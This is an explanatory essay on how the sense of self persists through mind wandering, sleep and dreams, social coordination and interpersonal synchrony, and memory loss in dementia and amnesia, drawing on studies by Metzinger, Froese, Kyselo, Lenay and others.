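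Baird and colleagues infer that mind wandering lets people plan their own lives. This fits their finding that people whose thoughts combined goals with themselves thought most about the future. But once the researchers had accounted for goals, how much people thought about themselves added almost nothing alone to the prediction of how much they thought about the future. Someone who thinks about tomorrow's train while cooking may therefore be planning a journey more than maintaining a sense of self.

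The preference for the future also depends on the setting. *Prospective memories in the wild* sampled all kinds of everyday thoughts and found that 32 per cent concerned the future and 6 per cent the past. However, *Manipulating the temporal locus and content of mind-wandering* notes that other studies found many thoughts about the past. Thoughts about the future and the past both tend to concern personally important matters.

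People with memory loss provide a harder test of what this self-related thought depends on. In *Mind-Wandering in People with Hippocampal Damage*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2018) spent two days following six men with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to relive past events. At 20 quiet moments, the researchers asked these men, and 12 healthy men, what they had just been thinking.

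| Share of thoughts | Healthy men | Men with hippocampal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Detached from the surroundings | 93% | 87% |
| Related to the self | 75% | 76% |
| About the past | 37% | 21% |
| Tied to a specific time and place | 73% | 25% |
| In the form of a visual scene | 64% | 12% |

The patients detached from their surroundings about as often as the other men and thought about themselves just as much, but they rarely pictured particular events. Their minds wandered mostly to general knowledge about themselves. One, for example, had been wondering whether he was a creative person. With only six patients, the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast with the other men is too large to dismiss. People can evidently keep thinking about themselves without reliving their past.

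### Maintaining the self or losing control of it

Metzinger, who thinks that people mistake a model in the brain for a self, takes a less favourable view of mind wandering. In *The myth of cognitive agency* (2013), he describes it as a recurring loss of mental autonomy, the ability to control one's own thinking. The crucial part of this ability is being able to veto, or stop, a train of thought. A person working out a sum knows that she can stop, but someone lost in a daydream has forgotten that she could. By the time she remembers, the daydream is already over or has become a deliberate fantasy.

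Metzinger (2015) adds in *M-Autonomy* that people experience wandering thoughts as their own without feeling that they are producing them. The same split between ownership and agency occurs when a friend lifts the cook's arm. Losing control of a thought therefore does not make it feel like someone else's, and the minimal self seems to survive the loss.

Metzinger claims that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives. He assumes that people are awake for 16 hours a day and that their minds wander for 40 per cent of that time, or 384 minutes. For sleep, he relies on studies in which researchers woke people and asked what had been on their minds. People reported something after 81.9 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most elaborate dreams, and after 43 per cent of awakenings from other stages. He estimates that sleep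 adds 86 minutes of uncontrolled experience in the REM stage and 161 minutes in the other stages.

These figures come to 631 of 1,207 conscious minutes, or 52 per cent, not two thirds. The result also depends on the disputed rate of mind wandering. If people's minds wandered for 60 per cent of the day, they would lack autonomy for 68 per cent of their conscious time, but at 10 per cent they would lack it for only 28 per cent. The sampling studies also mostly count off-task thoughts, which are not necessarily out of control. In *Prospective memories in the wild*, about half of people's thoughts about the future were deliberate.

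Metzinger speculates that mind wandering maintains a person's model of herself as someone who lasts through time. To save money or keep a promise, she has to represent the person who will later benefit or bear the burden as herself. Automatic thoughts about her past and future could maintain that representation for her to use when she regains control of her thoughts. On this view, mind wandering repeatedly interrupts her control but helps maintain the self that regains it. The two sides of the dispute are therefore compatible, since one concerns mind wandering's immediate drawbacks and the other its long-term function.

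The idea that mind wandering helps maintain a feeling of continuity in the long run is still only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to change how much people's minds wander over several weeks and see whether their feeling of continuity changed. Studies of what people think about when their minds wander can't settle this, since people may think about themselves often simply because their own affairs matter to them.

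### Wandering with a phone

A person's mind can wander while they are interacting with the world around them. In *Extended mind-wandering*, Bruineberg and Fabry (2022) describe a student, Robert, who is trying to follow a lecture. He takes out his phone, catches himself scrolling through social media and returns to the lecture. Like a daydream, his lapse is unplanned, has nothing to do with his task and ends when he notices it. But he is looking and scrolling throughout, and what appears on the screen depends on what he does. Bruineberg and Fabry conclude that his mind wandering extends into the phone.

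By the standard of mutual influence that Froese and colleagues use, Robert is coupled to the phone, because he and the feed respond to each other. One could object that this is distraction rather than mind wandering, which by definition requires decoupling from perception. Bruineberg and Fabry reply that researchers now often treat mind wandering as a family of similar states with no single defining feature. Under either definition, the example shows that a person can detach from the people around him by coupling to something else.

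Using a phone also takes people out of their current situation, which makes it harder to attribute the benefits of mind wandering to this decoupling. Phone use should provide the same benefits if they come from decoupling. If they come from thinking about one's own past and future, scrolling through other people's news probably provides fewer of them. Researchers could compare people who spend their idle moments on a phone with people who don't.

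Even without a phone, thought is never fully decoupled from stimulation. Metzinger (2017), in *Why is Mind Wandering Interesting for Philosophers?*, points out that signals from inside the body keep reaching the brain while the mind wanders, just as they do when people rest in a scanner.

### How sleep disconnects people from the world

Sleep weakens every kind of exchange with the world and other people. A sleeper barely moves, takes no part in conversation and usually does not notice quiet sounds. Sensory gating partly explains this. Most signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, which passes them on less reliably in non-REM sleep. In REM sleep, the brainstem also blocks most muscle activity, which keeps people from acting out their dreams.

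Sleep only partly blocks sensory signals from reaching the cortex. Sounds still produce responses in a sleeper's auditory cortex, and her brain responds differently to her own name than to other names. So sleep must also change what happens to signals after they arrive. Marcello Massimini and colleagues tested this in 2005 by sending a magnetic pulse directly into the premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, and recording the effects with EEG. In awake people, a first response after about 15 milliseconds was followed by a series of waves that spread to areas several centimetres away and lasted about 300 milliseconds. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger, but the activity stayed near the site of the pulse and ended within about 150 milliseconds.

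The pulse bypassed the eyes and ears, so the difference lay in how parts of the cortex communicate. A sound could reach a sleeper's auditory cortex and still have little effect on the rest of the brain. Massimini and colleagues suggest that this loss of communication helps explain why consciousness fades. The loss cannot always abolish experience, however, since people often report a thought or image when woken from non-REM sleep.

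When the brain disconnects from the world, its parts also become disconnected from one another. This may be why dreamless sleep leaves people without a sense of self, even though it shields them from the outside world. The sense of self apparently needs parts of the brain to keep influencing one another.

### Memory replay

The sleeping brain makes use of the day's events. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from the hippocampus of rats, where some neurons fire only when the animal is in a particular place. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored were more likely to fire together when it slept afterwards. Neuroscientists call this replay and think it helps turn recent experiences into lasting memories by strengthening connections between neurons.

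Replay is a good example of brain activity generated from within that preserves something from past interaction. It could help a person stay the same by storing what she has learned. But the recordings show only that a pattern connected with a place recurs, not that the rat experiences anything or that the pattern represents the rat as the one who was there.

Dreams often draw on recent waking life but rarely repeat events exactly, so they are not simply replay that people notice. For example, a dreamer may meet her sister in an office where her sister has never been. In 2003, Magdalena Fosse and colleagues compared 299 dream reports with the dreamers' records of their days. They found traces of recent waking life in 65 per cent of the reports, but at most 2 per cent repeated an event as it had happened.

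### The self in dreams

Most dreamers experience themselves as someone in a scene, usually with a body and nearly always with a point of view. Metzinger (2013), in *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, discusses dreams in which people feel present without a body, and similar out-of-body experiences in which they seem to be only a point in space. He and Olaf Blanke had earlier included identification with a whole body among the central features of the simplest kind of self-consciousness. Reports of these bodiless experiences led him to conclude that a sense of being located somewhere at the present moment is enough for this kind of self-consciousness. Some people in this bodiless state can still direct their attention and think.

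The reports show only that a dreamer need not *experience* a body to feel that she is someone. They do not show that the self can do without a body, because her heart is still beating and sending signals to her brain even if no body appears in the dream. The reports also rely on memory, and people may forget a faint bodily feeling by the time they describe the dream.

Dreaming impairs memory and control more than it impairs the point of view. A woman may dream that she is late for a school exam without remembering that she left school 20 years ago or finding the exam odd. Metzinger describes such lapses of memory and reasoning as severe and often unnoticed. Dreamers also rarely control their attention or thoughts. In a lucid dream, a person realises that she is dreaming and may regain some control, but such dreams are too rare to affect Metzinger's estimate of how much of life people spend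 without mental autonomy.

Dreams can also change who the dreamer identifies with, giving her another life or another body. She still distinguishes herself from the other people in the dream, although her own brain produces all of them. This partly supports the brain-bound view, because a boundary between self and other can appear with no other person present. But the boundary is misplaced, because the brain does not register these people as its own products and the dreamer takes them to be independent of her.

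Dreaming is a serious problem for the idea that the brain's own activity alone keeps the self stable. If that were true, the self should be most stable in REM sleep dreams, when the cortex is highly active and the senses have little influence on it. Dreamers keep a sense of being someone, but they often lose track of who they are, where they live and what has happened to them.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the brain's chemistry changes in REM sleep, as does activity in the frontal regions that help people check their reasoning. Dreaming would then show only that this kind of endogenous activity fails to maintain the self. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the original proposal, because the defender now has to say which features of waking activity maintain the self and whether they could continue without steady correction from the world. For example, when a woman who is awake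 briefly imagines that she is late for school, seeing her own kitchen is enough to correct her.

### Waking up as the same person

People usually know who they are as soon as they wake, even after hours of which they remember nothing. Continuous experience cannot explain this, and neither can continuous brain activity of one kind, because the brain passes through several very different states during the night. Someone who wakes from a dream of being a schoolgirl may be confused for a moment, but her usual sense of herself soon replaces the dream, which suggests that the most recent brain activity does not determine who a person feels she is.

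Sleep adjusts the connections between neurons but does not erase them. These connections probably restore the brain's usual spontaneous activity each morning, so they could restore the sense of self too. When communication across the cortex returns, they make the person's familiar knowledge, preferences and ways of reacting available again, without her having to recall the previous day first. The men with hippocampal damage could hardly relive earlier events, but they could still draw on what they knew about themselves.

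Her body also lasts through the night, and Thomas Fuchs gives this bodily continuity the main role. Her bedroom and the people in it are still there too, and those people will expect her to be the person they said good night to. These influences are hard to separate because a person nearly always wakes with the same brain, in the same body and among familiar things. Researchers could start by waking people at different stages of sleep and asking them, immediately and again some minutes later, how connected they feel to the person they were the day before. If the brain's connections are enough, the feeling should return as soon as people are alert. If the feeling also depends on renewed contact with the world, people who wake in a strange, dark room should take longer to recover it than people who wake at home.

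## How people coordinate and remain distinct

Sleep and daydreams weaken other people's influence for a while, but a person also has to remain herself during a conversation, when that influence is strong. Enactive theorists think an interaction can develop a pattern of its own that changes the people taking part, which would make it especially hard to explain how they remain themselves.

### Interactions that nobody controls

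When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they sometimes step to the same side. Each then moves across to let the other pass, and they block each other again. Neither intends this, but it continues because each person's attempt to get past prompts a matching attempt by the other.

In 2007, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a theory of such encounters called participatory sense-making. In enactive theory, sense-making is the way an organism evaluates its surroundings according to its needs, so that sugar counts as food for a hungry bacterium. It becomes participatory when people coordinate their actions and so affect what things mean to each of them. Kyselo explains that, in this theory, the interaction itself can become autonomous, meaning that it sustains its own organisation. The people must also remain autonomous. If one of them lost all control over her part, she would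 become a tool for the other, and the exchange would no longer be a social interaction.

By this definition, people who interact socially remain separate individuals, but a definition cannot explain how they do so. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also write that individuals "co-emerge as interactors with the interaction", which suggests that what each person is depends partly on the encounter.

### The extended body

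In *The extended body*, Froese and Fuchs (2012) describe how this dependence works between two human bodies. An angry man feels his anger partly as tension in his face and sharpness in his voice. His friend sees and hears these signs and feels uneasy, perhaps stiffening or drawing back. Her reaction then changes his anger. This happens in fractions of a second, too fast for either of them to control. Froese and Fuchs call this process inter-bodily resonance. They say that two people form an extended body when their interaction changes how each generates behaviour, and the changed behaviour helps to keep the interaction going.

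They illustrated the idea by rebuilding an earlier simulation. Two agents face each other and can move only left or right along an endless line. Each is 40 units wide and has one sensor in its middle, which switches on during contact. Both have the same network of three neurons. An evolutionary algorithm had selected networks for how far the pair had moved from the starting point at their last contact within 50 units of time. The agents have no signal for "left" or "right", so they must settle on a direction through contact alone.

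The evolved agents usually manage this. They move apart and back together in smaller and smaller swings, then travel in one direction while touching at fairly regular intervals. One leads and the other follows. When they lose contact, the leader has to slow down or the follower has to catch up.

Froese and Fuchs then replaced one agent with a recording of its movements. The agents' motors were slightly noisy, so the live agent never moved exactly as it had the first time, and the recording could not adjust. The live agent and the recording almost never established lasting contact. Two live agents usually did, even when the researchers raised the noise variance to 40 times its original level.

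Without noise, the live agent repeated its earlier behaviour. When Froese and Fuchs gave it a different starting state, it failed to coordinate with the recording even without noise. But if they switched to the recording after the pair had already found a common direction, the live agent stayed coordinated with it as long as there was no noise. So the partners' responses first bring each other's neurons into a suitable state, and later correct errors before they accumulate.

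Babies are also sensitive to whether a partner responds. In 1985, Murray and Trevarthen let two-month-old babies interact with their mothers over a live video link. When the researchers replaced the live video with a recording, the babies became distressed or withdrew. Some psychologists have suggested that babies have an innate mechanism for detecting whether someone is responding to them. The simulated agents are sensitive to the same difference without such a mechanism, so the babies' behaviour alone is not evidence for one.

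In each agent, contact determines which of two fixed points neural activity moves towards. While the pair interacts, repeated touches redirect this activity before it reaches either point, keeping it in a range that neither agent could maintain alone. If one partner disappears, the other soon moves in one direction at a constant speed.

The model's equations also imply that the agents can travel together only while their neural activity differs. The agents face each other, so the same activity would tend to send them in opposite directions. Both have the same network, and because contact is mutual, their sensors always give the same reading. If their neurons were ever in exactly the same state, their states would stay identical. After a long separation, both would settle at the same fixed point and the difference would disappear. In this model, then, interaction maintains a difference between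 the partners. The difference is only one of role, like leading and following in a dance, and neither agent registers which role it has.

Froese and Fuchs point out that a simulated agent loses its skill soon after its partner disappears. People need some way to keep the abilities they acquire with others, and Froese and Fuchs speculate that maturation, particularly during adolescence, may provide it. They also make the bolder claim that when two bodies become coupled in this way, the partners' experience extends too. The simulation can't support that claim because its agents don't experience anything.

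### Meeting by touch alone

In experiments with people, researchers can at least ask the participants what they felt. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes an experiment that reduced a social encounter almost entirely to touch. Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part, with the two members of each pair in separate rooms. Each person moved a mouse to explore an invisible line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a circle. When they met something on the line, small pins touched a finger of their free hand. The touch felt the same whatever the object was.

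Each person could meet the partner, a fixed object or a moving lure, all 4 pixels wide. The lure copied the partner's every movement at a distance of 50 pixels. When the two people met, which researchers call a perceptual crossing, both felt a touch, but when one person met the lure, the other felt nothing. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the partner to two people looking into each other's eyes, and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

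Participants clicked whenever they thought they had met their partner. Lenay and Stewart compared these clicks with the touches people received:

| Object | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Ratio of clicks to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were correct because people met their partner more than three times as often as the lure, an unresponsive copy of the partner. Per contact, they clicked at least as readily for the lure as for the partner. They could tell something moving from something fixed, but could not tell a responsive person from the lure.

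This happens because people reverse direction when they touch something, to check whether it is still there. When two people meet, both turn back, so they keep meeting. When one person meets the lure attached to her partner, the partner feels nothing and moves on, taking the lure along. The pair therefore solves a problem that neither person could solve alone, without either knowing how.

People can learn to use this pattern for themselves. In a second experiment, Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound, such as a car horn or a bicycle bell, and asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to which object. The sounds changed between sessions. Participants identified all three in 60 of 80 sessions, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. Most recognised the fixed object easily, which left a choice between the partner and the lure. The share who identified the partner correctly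 rose from 65 per cent in the first session to 85 per cent in the fourth. The sounds let them notice which object tended to stay with them. The timing of the partner's response also matters. *Médiations techniques et sentiment de présence* reports that people made more mistakes when the researchers delayed each touch by 300 or 600 milliseconds.

Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, asked what such meetings feel like. They tested ten pairs in up to 20 one-minute trials and allowed each person one click per trial. After each trial, those who had clicked rated how clearly they experienced the other's presence when they clicked, from "no experience" to "clear experience". Over 194 trials, 72 per cent of clicks were correct, and in 41 per cent of trials both partners clicked correctly.

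People reported a clear experience for 44 per cent of the clicks in trials where both partners were right. When only the person giving the rating was right, the figure was 20 per cent, hardly more than the 16 per cent for mistaken clicks. In a statistical model of the ratings, joint success raised them, with an estimated effect of 0.69 (between 0.31 and 1.06), but individual success had no reliable effect (−0.16, between −0.55 and 0.20). Froese and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adolescents reported the clearest experiences in jointly successful trials.

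They consider two explanations. The weaker is that the interaction shapes two separate experiences, and the stronger is that the partners share a single experience, which each has from their own point of view. Pairs who were both right were more likely to click within three seconds of each other than pairs who were not both right (an estimated 25 against 14 per cent), which supports the stronger explanation. But there was no clear direct link between clicking close together and a clearer experience. The two partners' ratings were also almost unrelated once the model accounted for learning, success and timing, whereas we might expect ratings of a single shared experience to rise and fall together. The weaker explanation is enough to explain these results, since a good interaction could help both partners to feel each other clearly and to click correctly.

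Participants were rating how clearly they felt someone else, so close coordination seems to have made the partner stand out. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that coordination makes people merge. However, Froese and colleagues did not ask whether the participants' sense of themselves changed. Froese's group has since repeated the experiment while recording both partners' EEG. The group finished collecting data in April 2026, according to OIST's *ECSU updates (May 2026)*, a newsletter from his institute in Okinawa.

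### Coordinating without locking

In these experiments, partners repeatedly meet and drift apart. A simple equation shows how two rhythms can do something similar without either giving way to the other. It extends a model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985 to explain how people move two fingers in rhythm. Let φ be the relative phase, which is how far one rhythm is ahead of the other in its cycle. For two people walking side by side, φ is 0° when they are in step and 180° when one puts down her left foot as the other puts down his right. It changes according to

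dφ/d*t* = δω − *a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ.

Here δω is the difference between the two walkers' preferred paces, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the coupling. The *a* term pulls the walkers into step. The *b* term can also stabilise walking in opposite phase, but if both walkers prefer the same pace, this pattern is stable only when *b* is more than a quarter of *a*.

In the simplest case, *b* = 0 and *a* = 1. The rhythms lock together if φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = δω. If δω is 0.8, φ settles at about 53°, so the naturally faster walker stays roughly a seventh of a cycle ahead. The two now walk at the same pace, and if they adjust equally, preferred speeds of 5.4 and 4.6 both become 5.0.

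If δω is 1.1, they can never lock, because sin φ cannot exceed 1. But φ changes very slowly near 90°, where its rate is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, compared with 2.1 on the opposite side of the cycle. One full cycle of the relative phase takes

*T* = 2π / √(δω² − *a*²) = 2π / √0.21 ≈ 13.7

units of time. Without coupling, it would take 2π/1.1, or about 5.7. For about 9.5 of the 13.7 units, φ is between 45° and 135°, so the walkers spend 69 per cent of the time in a quarter of the possible relations between them. Then the faster one slips ahead, and they approach the same relation again.

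This is metastability, a regime in which coupled systems repeatedly approach coordination and drift apart without locking together. It lets the walkers coordinate without losing their individual rhythms. With preferred speeds of 5.55 and 4.45, they average about 5.23 and 4.77, which are closer together but still different.

The example is also relevant to the 2013 proposal that people need to decouple temporarily to keep a stable self. The coupling strength *a* is 1 throughout, so the walkers always influence each other, but they repeatedly fall out of step because their own tendencies differ by slightly more than the coupling can overcome. If conversations work similarly, a person may not need to withdraw from one to keep her own rhythm.

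However, a separate rhythm doesn't by itself create a felt boundary. Two pendulum clocks on a shared shelf can influence each other's timing without feeling anything. Relative phase also describes the pair, so it doesn't mark either rhythm as "mine" or show who is adjusting to whom. The same equation could describe someone trying to walk in time with a metronome, even though only she adjusts.

People can still feel distinct from each other when their rhythms synchronize. Two singers who keep perfect time, for example, still know whose voice is whose. A bad mood can also spread between friends without their movements being synchronized.

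### Distinction and participation

Kyselo's theory of the self is about what people want from each other, whereas the equation describes rhythms. The philosopher Hans Jonas used the term "needful freedom" for an organism's dependence on matter but not on any particular piece of it, and Kyselo thinks people depend on relationships in the same way. A person always needs relationships, but she can leave one and enter another, and this freedom helps make her an individual.

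In this theory, a self has to balance two needs. The first is distinction, or being someone in one's own right. A person may feel distinct when she is nervous in front of an audience, or when she is finally alone after a day in company. The second is participation, or being open to others and willing to be affected by them, as when a person falls in love or dances a tango. People can feel both at once, as when a conference speaker feels cut off from her critics but is still eager to talk to them. Too much distinction leads to isolation and too much participation to a loss of individuality, and Kyselo calls both outcomes social death. When a person moves too far towards one need, the other pulls her back.

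Kyselo compares this balance to the way a body regulates itself, except that the balance depends on other people, who may refuse to cooperate. She thinks the body makes it possible to take part in relationships and keep track of them, but she does not equate it with the self.

Kyselo and Tschacher (2014), in *An enactive and dynamical systems theory account of dyadic relationships*, turn the theory into a map with two axes, distinction and participation. Each person tends to return to a preferred region of the map. A novelist who withdraws to a cabin to finish a book is high in distinction and low in participation, and a request for help from a friend in trouble pushes her towards more participation. The model predicts that a relationship lasts if the couple develops a preferred region together, and that both partners do well if this region is in balance with what each of them prefers.

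The map describes recovery well. After an evening in a crowd, many people want to be alone for a while, and after a week alone in a cabin they may want company. But Kyselo and Tschacher give no units for distinction or participation, so nobody can yet calculate how far the novelist will move or when she will return. Until researchers can measure both, almost any behaviour can be made to fit the map after it has happened.

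A deeper objection concerns Kyselo's claim that social relations are part of what makes up the self and do not merely influence it. In *The Fragile Nature of the Social Mind* (2015), she writes that there would be no self as a whole without continued engagement with others. She makes this claim while criticising the philosopher Alva Noë's account of perception as a skill of using movement to gain access to the world. Following Evan Thompson, she argues that such a skill requires someone who has it, because knowledge implies a knower. The same objection could be made to her own theory, since participation implies a participant. If a baby becomes a self by taking part in exchanges with her parents, it is unclear who takes part in the first exchange.

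Kyselo could answer that taking part in an interaction requires a body but not yet a self. Two people become dance partners only by dancing, but each must already be able to move and listen. A newborn baby can already move, feel and regulate her own body. On Kyselo's view, she then becomes a self by distinguishing herself from other people. This avoids the circle of needing a self to become one, but only if the newborn has no minimal self. The philosopher Dan Zahavi and others hold that a bodily minimal self exists from birth and that other people are its context. If they are right, other people can shape a self but do not create it.

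The evidence does not clearly favour either side. Kyselo mentions research in which people excluded from a game showed activity in the same brain circuits as people in physical pain. This could mean that the self is social and exclusion injures it directly, or that bodies evolved to treat exclusion as dangerous because people survive better in groups. Kyselo acknowledges that the interpretation depends on the theory one starts with. A fetus already gets some practice connecting its movements with what it feels, which suggests that part of the bodily boundary begins to form before any face-to-face exchange. Kyselo's theory is therefore more convincing about a person's sense of who she is among other people than about the minimal self.

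She also counts imagined company and a person's relation to herself as social, so a novelist who still feels like herself after days alone is not a counterexample to the theory. But an imagined friend is a product of the novelist's own brain and memory. If imagined company can maintain a self, part of what keeps that self stable is the kind of internally generated activity that Froese and colleagues pointed to in 2013.

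### Synchrony and closeness

If closeness blurs the line between people, we might expect signs of it in their bodies and brains. Researchers often look for synchrony, meaning that signals from two people rise and fall together. The main difficulty is that people can be synchronised without influencing each other. *Physiological Synchrony Across Modalities Within and Between Individuals* (2026) found synchronised heart rates, breathing rates and skin conductance in concert audiences, and attributed them to the music the listeners shared. If two listeners' heart rates each correlate at 0.6 with the same music, and nothing else connects them, their heart rates will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other.

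One control is to compare real partners with people who never played or worked together. *Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance* (2026) did this with 30 pairs of pianists. Heart-rate synchrony averaged 0.353 for real partners and 0.131 for random pairings of pianists from different duos. Real partners also had more similar changes in skin conductance, which reflects arousal. The difference is large, but it may not come from the pianists' influence on each other as people, because partners also hear the same notes at the same moments and probably exert themselves in the same loud passages.

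A stricter control is to remove the shared task. In *Interpersonal Synchronization of Autonomic Physiology via Mere Visual Contact* (2026), pairs sat face to face without talking or gesturing, and had nothing to do or watch together. In some trials, a screen blocked their view of each other. Any extra synchrony when they could see each other is unlikely to come from outside events, and the researchers conclude that visual contact alone can synchronise involuntary bodily signals. In one of the two experiments they analysed, pairs had also received weak electrical stimulation that was in phase in the two brains, out of phase or fake. The stimulation had no observable effect on how the pairs behaved, so synchronising two people's brain rhythms from outside may have little effect on how they interact.

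People tend to feel closer when they are in synchrony. The review *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* (2026) describes groups whose heartbeats became more synchronised when they interacted, and more so when members reported stronger cohesion. In economic games, synchrony in skin conductance predicted whether partners would cooperate, especially when they could see each other. Discover Magazine's *Brains Might Sync As People Interact* reports similar links between brain synchrony and feelings of empathy and connection. These are correlations, and closeness could be causing the synchrony, since people who already like each other may look at each other more and become synchronised as a result.

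Well-timed brush strokes can make a stranger's face seem more like one's own. This illusion is better evidence that synchrony can alter the line between self and other, because the researchers controlled the timing. But the synchrony was between what one person saw and felt, not between two people's actions. *Inter-brain ERPs alignment during a joint Simon task* (2026) comes closer to everyday interaction. In this task, two people each respond to a different signal, and the partner's half of the task affects their reactions even though they could ignore it. The researchers propose that aligned brain responses indicate how far the two have integrated self and other. But both people see the same signals at the same time, so their responses could align for that reason alone. To use alignment as a measure of this integration, researchers would need to show that it varies with what people feel.

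*Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* (2025) found more physiological synchrony during a joint task than at rest, and more between real partners than between artificially matched ones. Synchrony was also higher when the task was new and lower in people with social anxiety. It should therefore be interpreted with caution, because it depends on the situation and the person as well as on the relationship.

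*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) describes the mutual prediction theory, which explains why two people's brains may show similar activity while they interact. The brain uses overlapping systems to perform and predict actions. When one cook reaches for the oil and another expects her to, their brain activity can therefore be similar, even though they have different roles and both know who is reaching.

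Most measures of synchrony also ignore what information the brain activity carries. *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* (2025) compared the information in people's brain signals and found that it became more similar in pairs who had worked out rules together. Partners can learn to sort pictures in the same way and still distinguish themselves from each other.

People's brain activity may become less synchronised when they are deeply involved in an interaction. Froese, Loh and Putri (2024), in *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, propose that when people act on their own motives, their brain activity becomes more variable and so harder to align with a partner's. They illustrated this with two model brains of ten oscillators each. When they widened the range of the oscillators' natural frequencies from 39–41 to 30–50, the average correlation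 between the model brains fell from 0.32 to 0.045.

The coordination equation predicts such a fall, because larger differences in natural pace make locking harder. The simulation assumes that personal involvement widens the range of frequencies, so it doesn't test the proposal. But the proposal is useful for distinguishing a loss of synchrony from decoupling. In the equation, rhythms can drift apart while influencing each other as strongly as before, so we can't tell from a drop in synchrony alone whether someone has withdrawn from a conversation or has just said something her partner did not expect.

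## Memory, habits, belongings and life story

Most people feel that they are the same person they were last winter, and many keep this feeling even after losing their memories. Some seem to lose it, as we would expect if the feeling depended on memory in the way John Locke thought identity did. He argued in the seventeenth century that a person's identity reaches back as far as her consciousness of past actions does. Davis and colleagues wrote their 2026 review to find out what besides memory could support the feeling.

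### Six possible supports

Davis and colleagues screened 2,025 records from three databases, followed up citations, and ended with 153 publications from 1987 to 2025. Together, the publications cover six possible sources of self-continuity, and some cover more than one.

| Possible source | Publications | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for particular past events | 45 | Patient studies with conflicting results |
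| Interoception | 13 | Mostly theory |
| The body, including habits and skills | 41 | Theory, interviews and case studies |
| The experience and processing of time | 17 | Theory, plus comparisons between ages, cultures and psychiatric conditions |
| A stable course of life | 56 | Many studies of people whose lives were disrupted |
| Nostalgia | 25 | Mostly studies that link it with stronger self-continuity |

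The numbers reflect where researchers have looked, so they are a poor guide to what matters most. The methods also vary, from questionnaires to brain recordings, and Davis and colleagues complain that it is often unclear whether a study measures a direct feeling of continuity, a considered judgement about it, or something else. This is a particular problem in research on memory loss, where the findings seem to depend heavily on what people are asked.

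### Feeling the same without remembering

Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018), in *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, asked older people whether they were still the same person as in their early 20s. Participants first completed 20 sentences beginning "I am" about themselves now, then another 20 about themselves as young adults, so that they had something to compare. Seven of the 14 people with Alzheimer's disease said yes, as did seven of the 14 with mild cognitive impairment (a milder loss of memory) and 11 of the 25 healthy people. The groups were small, so these figures are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

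More surprisingly, fewer than half of the healthy people said yes. In an earlier study by Troll and Skaff, almost everyone aged 85 or over felt essentially the same as in their 20s. Tippett and colleagues counted "yes and no" as a no, and their sentence task may have reminded people how much they had changed.

The researchers then asked participants to explain how they could have changed so much and still be the same person. They scored the answers from 1, for naming a few surface traits, to 5, for weighing several possible explanations. Half of the Alzheimer's group scored 1, compared with 16 per cent of the healthy group. One patient said only that she had always helped people and talked to anyone who talked to her. Within the Alzheimer's group, people whose explanations scored higher were less sure that they were the same person (a correlation of −0.61).

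Participants also told their life stories in four chapters, with ten minutes for each. Patients included expected events such as marriage about as often as healthy people did, but the order of events and the connections between them were harder to follow. Patients who best explained how one event had led to another, or had changed them, were again the least likely to say they were the same (−0.84). With so few patients, these correlations are imprecise, but they count against the idea that people need a good life story to feel like the same person over time. Tippett and colleagues suggest that the doubtful patients may have been thinking harder about the question. If so, a "no" doesn't always mean that someone has lost the feeling of being the same person.

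*Discontinuity in the Subjective Experience of Self Among People with Mild-To-Moderate Dementia* (Clare, Martyr and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger survey that used a simpler question. In it, 1,465 people with dementia in Britain said whether they agreed with the statement "I am still the same person as I have always been". About 72 per cent agreed, 6 per cent were neutral and 21 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed scored almost the same as everyone else on a test of memory and other mental abilities (69.5 against 69.7). If memory loss directly destroyed the feeling of continuity, they should have scored lower.

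They did differ in mood, averaging 52 on a well-being scale compared with 63 for the others, and they were lonelier and more depressed. Feeling like a different person could make someone unhappy, but depression could also make people feel unlike themselves, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two. Awareness probably matters too, since only six of the 103 people who acknowledged no difficulties from their dementia disagreed with the statement. Some people may feel the same partly because they don't notice what has changed. Clare and colleagues did not survey healthy people, so we can't tell how many would have disagreed without dementia.

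A few people with severe memory loss, by contrast, report feeling again and again that they have just woken up. Clive Wearing, who developed one of the worst recorded cases of amnesia after a brain infection, repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake, as if for the first time. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar cases from a hospital in Toulouse, all in people whose hippocampus had been damaged on both sides of the brain by inflammation. All three could hold a conversation, but from time to time they suddenly felt that they had just woken up, although they had not been asleep. One woman said she felt she was "re-existing today" and had not seen or heard from herself in a very long time.

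Servais and colleagues think that these patients can't connect the present moment with the one just before it, so each moment can feel like a new beginning. They offer this as a hypothesis, since other people with severe amnesia don't usually report such awakenings. People with Alzheimer's disease don't either, perhaps because their hippocampus deteriorates slowly enough for them to adapt.

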